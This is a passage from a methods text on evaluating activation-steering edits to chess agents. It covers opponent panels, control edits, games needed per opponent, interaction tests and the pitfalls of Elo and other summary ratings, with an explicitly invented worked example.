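A researcher can remove the uncertainty about whether the game will stay on the expected line by starting from the same positions and scripting the opponent's replies. If the edited agent plays the planned move in 80% of the scripted lines and in 80% of the live games that reach the target position, a low overall rate in live games is due to games that left the expected line before reaching it.

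The edit's success rate can differ between scripted and live games even when the edit works in the same way in both. If Leela always plays its most probable move, the same edit and the same sequence of moves lead to the same choice against every opponent. A lower rate of 60% in live games would then mean that the edit works less well, on average, in the lines that live opponents follow than in the full set of scripted lines, which includes those that live opponents usually leave.

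A second script can test how the agents handle unexpected replies. The researcher takes the erratic engine's departures from the expected line in earlier games and plays them against both the edited and unedited agents. This corresponds to adding or removing a wall in Sokoban, and shows whether the edited agent still finds a new plan when it needs one.

The script also needs a rule for when the agent leaves the line, because the next scripted reply may then be illegal or make no sense. The simplest rule is that an ordinary engine takes over. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) used a similar combination in social games between language models. Human reviewers judged fully scripted opponents realistic in 13 of 30 episodes. They judged opponents realistic in 29 of 30 when the script applied only after a certain trigger and a language model made the other decisions. The trigger may never occur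 if the tested model acts differently beforehand, so the results should include how often it occurred. Realistic replies matter most for agents that take the whole game so far as input, such as Chess-GPT.

### Bias from selecting games after the edit

An edit can influence which games follow the expected line. Comparing the scores of the edited and unedited agents only in those games can therefore show an effect where none exists.

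Suppose the edited and unedited agents each play 1,000 games, half against careful opponents and half against careless ones. Both agents score 40% against careful opponents and 70% against careless ones, whether or not the game follows the line, so the edit has no effect on the score. The unedited agent's line requires quiet replies, which careful opponents usually find and careless ones usually miss. The edited agent's line consists of checks, which leave both groups few alternatives.

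| | Unedited agent | Edited agent |
|---|---|---|
| Careful opponents who followed the line | 400 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| Careless opponents who followed the line | 100 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| Score in games that followed the line | 46% | 55% |
| Score in all games | 55% | 55% |

The selected games show a 9-point gain only because their edited arm has more careless opponents. The main score comparison should therefore include every game in which the researcher planned to use the edit, along with the corresponding games of the unedited agent, whether or not the opponent followed the expected line.

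To study the target positions more closely, the researcher can compare both networks' moves on the same recorded positions, so that neither network has an easier set. Those positions may still be unusual, because the edited agent helped to shape the games they come from. Scripted lines from starting positions chosen before any editing avoid that problem too.

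## Combining opponents in one study and reading the results

An edit that helps against one opponent and hurts against another can look useful, harmful or inert, depending on whom the agent plays. A study with several opponents can reveal this if the researcher chooses them before seeing how the edited agent does. The full design has six steps:

1. State the claim that the study will test.
2. Choose an opponent panel that bears on the claim, meaning a set of different opponents that both the edited and the unedited agent will play.
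3. Fix the openings, and have each agent play every opening once with each colour.
4. Add a control edit, such as a random vector of the same length as the steering vector.
5. Calculate how many games each pairing needs.
6. Play all the games in the same period, then test whether the edit's effect differs between opponents.

### The claim and the panel

| Claim about the edit | Main measure | Panel |
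|---|---|---|
| It makes the agent stronger | Score | Two or more engines that make different kinds of mistakes, and the unedited copy |
| It changes the agent's style | Rate of a behaviour, such as sacrifices per game | The unedited copy, a cautious engine and an aggressive engine |
| It makes the agent easier or harder to exploit | Score against the most successful exploiter | Exploiters trained separately against each agent, from the same starting state |
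| It changes results against people | Score in each rating band | People from those bands, and a human-like model for pilot games |

The opponents in a panel should differ in the kinds of mistakes they make as well as in strength, so a node-limited engine or an unrelated network adds more information than another Stockfish skill level.

At least one of the opponents should have played no part in choosing the steering strength. Opponents that learn need to be reset before each arm, and human opponents should not know which version of the agent they face.

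### Openings, colours and control edits

*Temporal-Difference Learning for Dragonchess* (2026) is a good model for keeping conditions equal. It compares five programs for Dragonchess, a chess variant with three boards. Each pair plays 1,000 games, and each program moves first in half of them. The programs that search all look two moves ahead, counting each side's move separately, so they differ only in how they evaluate positions.

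The study tests significance on decisive games alone. With an edited agent, this test could miss a drop in score caused by extra draws. Suppose the unedited agent wins 300 games, loses 200 and draws 500, and the edited agent wins 150, loses 100 and draws 750. Both win 60% of their decisive games, but if a draw counts as half a win, the score falls from 55% to 52.5%.

Games from the same starting position tend to have similar results. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026) had 12 language models each play 119 winning Chinese chess endgames three times against a strong engine. The best model won 22.1% of its games. If its chances had been the same in every position, it would have won at least once from about 53% of them, but it did so from 39%. Three games from one position therefore carry less information than three games from different positions. Chai and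 colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole positions to calculate their error margins, and chess researchers can do the same with openings.

The control edit tests whether any disturbance of the network would have had the same effect. The usual control is a random vector of equal length, but it may hardly affect the agent. *Angular Steering* (2025), which steers language models by rotating their activations within a plane, reports little or no effect from randomly chosen planes in five of six models. Even if an edit outperforms such a control, the researcher can't be sure that the named concept is responsible.

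In the Leela experiments, Sandmann and colleagues found that steering with several concepts unrelated to safety also solved more puzzles than steering with random vectors. They suspected that steering with some concepts simply favours captures, checks or sacrifices, which often win puzzles. Across 31 concepts, those that tracked such moves more closely did tend to steer better, but three of the four safety-related concepts did better than this relation predicted.

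A study of whole games could use two controls besides a random vector of the same length as the real edit. One is a vector for an unrelated concept, such as pawn structure. The other is a random vector scaled up until it changes the agent's move as often as the real edit does. The agent should play the whole panel of opponents under each control, because the effect of a general loss of strength on results also depends on the opponent.

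### Games needed for each opponent

Suppose the unedited agent's true score is p₁ and the edited agent's is p₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each agent needs about

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

games. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The formula ignores draws, which usually reduce the number. For an edit that costs 100 Elo points against everyone, it gives these figures:

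| Opponent | Score before | Score after | Games per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50.0% | 36.0% | about 190 |
| 400 Elo weaker | 90.9% | 84.9% | about 460 |
| 400 Elo stronger | 9.1% | 5.3% | about 740 |

Setting each engine to a level where the unedited agent scores about 50% therefore saves more than half of the games.

Showing that an effect differs between two opponents takes more games than showing that it exists, because the comparison involves four scores instead of two, each with its own random error. When scores are near 50%, detecting a gap of 14 points between two effects takes about 400 games for each pairing of agent and opponent. Detecting a gap of 7 points takes about 1,600.

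### A worked study

Suppose a researcher steers the Leela network away from caution and tests it against two engines. Engine A is a version of Stockfish that makes random mistakes, and engine B is a different program with a small node limit. The researcher has used a pilot to set both engines to a level where the unsteered network scores about 50%. In the main series, each cell has 1,000 games, and the control cells divide theirs among ten random vectors. The results are invented.

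| | Engine A | Engine B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited agent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Random vectors | 49% | 48% | 48.5% |
| Edited agent | 57% | 43% | 50% |
| Effect of the edit | +7 points | −7 points | 0 |
| Standard error of the effect | 2.2 points | 2.2 points | 1.6 points |

A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that steering has no effect on playing strength. Testing only against engine A would show a gain of 49 Elo points, and testing only against engine B would show a loss of 49.

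An interaction test asks whether the two effects differ by more than chance would explain. Here the difference is 7 − (−7) = 14 points. Without draws, the variance of one game's result is at most 0.25, so the standard error of the difference is at most

√(4 × 0.25/1,000) = 0.032

or 3.2 points. The difference is about 4.4 standard errors from zero. If the edit had the same effect against both engines, a gap this large would occur about once in 100,000 studies. The 95% interval runs from about 8 to 20 points.

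The random vectors lower the score slightly against both engines, and their two effects differ by only one point. The reversal therefore comes from the steering vector and not from disturbing the network in general. A careful author might write:

*Steering raised the score by 7 points against engine A (95% interval 3 to 11) and lowered it by 7 points against engine B (3 to 11), with 1,000 games per agent and opponent. The effects differ by 14 points (8 to 20), so we make no claim about strength in general.*

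Separate significance tests for each opponent can't replace the interaction test. If the edit had gained 5 points against A and 3 against B, with the same standard errors, only the first gain would be significant. But the two gains would differ by 2 points, with a standard error of 3.2, which is no evidence that the opponent matters.

A larger panel needs one overall test first, because five opponents form ten pairs and the widest gap among them may be luck. The researcher subtracts the average effect from each opponent's effect, divides by the standard error and adds up the squares. If all five effects are really equal, this sum exceeds 9.5 in only 5% of studies. (The simple version assumes that the standard errors are about equal.)

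The size of an interaction also depends on whether the effects are measured in scores or Elo. The same Elo loss lowers the score more against an equal opponent than against a much stronger one, so a test on scores can show an interaction even when the loss of strength is identical. Repeating the test on Elo differences removes this problem to the extent that the Elo formula fits. A reversal like the one in the worked study doesn't need this check, because converting scores to Elo never changes the sign of an effect.

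### How a summary rating can mislead

A rating describes only an agent's standing in a particular pool, though authors often want one number for the abstract and a rating seems to provide it. *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) illustrates this with a network that learned to copy Stockfish's moves in standard chess and was then also tested in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start of the game.

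| Pool | Rating in standard chess | Rating in Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish levels 0 to 4 | 88 (third of six players) | −110 (fifth of six) |
| People and bots on Lichess | 1550 | 1571 |

The tournament ratings average zero over all six players, so when the network's rating falls, the others' ratings rise. The network went from about 106 points above the average of the five Stockfish levels to 132 below it, a drop of nearly 240. On Lichess, its two ratings differ by less than their error margins.

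Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people rely on memorised openings, which are of little use in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches the same way in both games. If so, the network and its human opponents both got worse, which would explain why the network's rating against them hardly changed. This explanation is uncertain because Lichess rates the two games in separate pools and the team could not control who played the network. Changing the starting position also differs from editing activations, but an edit that leads to positions in which everyone plays badly could leave a rating unchanged in the same way.

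Fixing one player's rating gives all the ratings a common reference point, but the gaps between the other players' ratings still depend on who plays whom. Jones, for example, assigned zero to MoHex, a program that plays Hex perfectly on the boards in that study.

Near-identical opponents distort ratings further. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, give an example in which agent A scores 55% against B, B scores 52% against C, and A scores 90% against C. Elo ratings fitted to these three results predict that A will score about 78% against C. With ten copies of B in the pool, the prediction drops to 63%, because the ratings are fitted to twenty close matches involving B and the one lopsided match between A and C has little influence on them.

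Steering studies can easily create such copies, for example when a researcher enters ten versions of one network that differ only slightly in steering strength. If the researcher in the worked study added two more Stockfish levels, and the edit gained 7 points against each of them too, the average effect would rise from 0 to +3.5 points, with a standard error of 1.1. The edit would then seem to make the agent significantly stronger, even though the agent would still score 7 points lower against engine B with the edit than without it.

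Elo can also put players in the wrong order when some pairs play more often than others, even if the stronger of any two players does at least as well against every third player. Tang and colleagues prove that if all pairs play equally often, Elo puts the players in the same order as their average scores, given enough games.

### Alternatives to averages and Elo

Researchers have proposed several other ways to combine results, some based on game theory and others on social choice theory, which studies how to combine many voters' preferences into one decision.

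| Method | How it rates an agent | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | Mean over the panel | The panel contains each kind of opponent in the right proportion |
| Elo | One number that predicts scores | Rating gaps add up, and there are no matchup terms |
| Multidimensional Elo | A rating plus extra numbers for style | A few numbers capture the matchups |
| Nash averaging | Score against a mix of opponents chosen to be as hard as possible | One side's gain is the other's loss, and the hardest mix is the one that matters |
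| Voting | Each opponent ranks the agents by their results, and a voting rule combines the rankings | Only the order matters, not the size of the gaps |
| α-Rank | Share of time that an evolving population would spend using the agent | The model of evolution measures quality |
| Deviation rating | Expected change in payoff from switching to the agent at a stable outcome | The payoffs of every player are known |

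Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which scores every agent against a weighted mix of opponents. The weights come from the equilibrium of a game in which one player picks an agent and the other picks an opponent. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by choosing differently. If several mixes qualify, the method uses the most even one. In the worked study, each engine gets half the weight, and the edited and unedited agents tie. If the panel contains engine A three times, the three copies share A's half of the weight, so the agents still tie.

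The method is very pessimistic, however. Suppose the edit gained 20 points against A and lost only 1 against B. Nash averaging would put about 95% of the weight on B, and the result would still be a tie. Lanctot and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied the method to eight agents on 54 Atari games. The equilibrium put weight on only four of the games. After they added results from two more players, it again used four games, but only one of them was among the original four.

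Lanctot and colleagues recommend voting methods, especially maximal lotteries, which choose a random mix of agents that no other mix would beat in a vote. Near-copies of an agent can't change the outcome under this rule. But in a panel study the opponents are the voters, so a copied opponent still votes twice. If engine A is in the panel three times, the edited agent wins the vote by three to one. Lanctot and colleagues accept this deliberately, because it lets an evaluator decide how much each task counts. A researcher who uses voting must still choose a balanced panel.

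Nash averaging also applies only when one side's gain is the other's loss, which rules out negotiations and the prisoner's dilemma. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) extend the protection against copies to games with any number of players and any payoffs. They look for joint patterns of play in which no player would gain by switching to a fixed strategy, and choose the most stable one, where switching would lower a player's payoff the most. A strategy's rating is the expected change in payoff from switching to it, so the best possible rating is zero.

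For a single edit, a table of the effects against each opponent is usually more useful than any of these ratings. If the edited agent does at least as well as the unedited one against every opponent, neither its average score nor its deviation rating can be lower. The choice of rating method matters most when the edit helps against some opponents and hurts against others, but that is the main finding in such cases, and a single number hides it.

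Researchers who still want a summary can test how much it changes when an opponent is duplicated. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes a test of this kind for ranking methods. It adds eight near-copies to a pool of eight agents and examines how the originals are ranked. In a panel study, the researcher can count each opponent twice in turn and recalculate the average. In the worked study, the average effect is 0, but it becomes +2.3 points if A counts twice and −2.3 if B does. A summary whose sign depends on which opponent is duplicated doesn't belong in an abstract.

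### Common patterns and the next test

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Effect only against the unedited copy | The copy shares the agent's other judgements, so the edit decides more games; the edit exploits the copy's own blind spot; the engine match had too few games | Play both agents against an unrelated engine, with enough games to detect an effect half as large |
| Effect only against weak engines | The edit provokes random blunders; the researcher tuned it on that engine; scores against strong engines are too close to zero | Use a second weak engine that makes a different kind of mistake, and set the strong engine so that the unedited agent scores about 50% |
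| Effect fades over games | The opponent learns to counter the edit; it memorises repeated openings; the first games were lucky | Restart the opponent, use new openings and measure the whole curve for both agents |
| Effect in puzzles but not in play | Suitable positions are rare; losses elsewhere cancel the gain; the agent finds the first move but misses the follow-up | Play the puzzle positions out against an engine, then count how often similar positions arise in full games |
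| Control edit has the same effect | Any disturbance of that size would do it | Try weaker edits and vectors for unrelated concepts |
| Opposite effects against different engines | The edit changes style more than strength | Replay the same positions against both engines to see which moves gain or lose |

An opponent that improves will lower both agents' scores, so a fall in the edited agent's score alone does not establish the fading pattern.

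Chai and colleagues measured how often language models won after finding the reference first move. When the models could see the updated board, they chose that move in 26.1% of trials and won 13.9% of those. They won 0.8% of the trials that began with a different move. At these rates, an edit that led the models to find the reference move in ten more trials per hundred would add about 1.3 wins. A puzzle test that checked only the first move would overstate the gain several times.

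The models often failed to predict the defender's replies. They could try out lines on a copy of the board, but had to supply those replies themselves. In 49.3% of the cases that Chai and colleagues could compare, the engine played a different reply from the one the model had supplied. The models also won less often when the mate was longer. They won 11.1% of games in which the shortest known mate took five moves, counting both sides, and 1.8% when it took eleven.

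Leela is less likely to fail for this reason. For the separate set of puzzles where its solution had vanished, Sandmann and colleagues kept only those in which the network gave each later winning move a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so it should often be able to finish the attacks that steering makes it start. If the steered network gained nothing in whole games, the first things to check would be how often such attacks are available and how often it attacks when it should not.

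### The cost of a panel

A panel multiplies the number of games, but the total is still modest for small networks and engines. Three agents (edited, unedited and control) playing five opponents for 1,000 games each need 15,000 games. The Dragonchess programs played 10,000 games in about six minutes, although they searched only two moves deep. Sandmann and colleagues played about 288,000 games in their league of 16 versions of Leela, made by cutting the network off after each layer. Testing their steered network against a five-member panel would have taken about 5% as many.

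A panel of opponents needn't increase the total number of games if the claim concerns the average effect. Playing 250 games against each of four equally matched opponents measures the average as precisely as playing 1,000 games against one. The individual effects are less certain, since the gap between any two has a standard error of about 6 points. Such a study would miss many moderate gaps but would usually detect one of 18 points or more, while a study with only one opponent could not detect any.

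The objection is much stronger for exploiters, which can take thousands of GPU-days to train, and for human opponents, whom the researcher usually has to pay. A researcher who claims only that an edit gains points against engines doesn't need exploiters or human opponents.

### Choosing two opponents

If only two opponents are affordable, the best pair depends on the claim.

To measure strength, the researcher should keep two unrelated engines as opponents, one that makes random mistakes and one that searches too little. Testing against the unedited copy takes fewer games, but a gain against it may come from mistakes that both networks share.

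For a style edit, the copy is worth keeping because it shows how behaviour changes against a familiar opponent. The second opponent should be an engine that leads the game into different positions, such as an aggressive engine if the copy is cautious. For a plan edit, the second opponent should be an engine that often departs from the expected line.

To measure exploitability, a study should train two exploiters with equal budgets, one against the edited agent and one against the unedited agent. Each exploiter must then play both agents.

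A study of an effect on people needs human opponents from the rating band in question. The second opponent should be a human-like model for that band, which the researcher can use to plan the trial.
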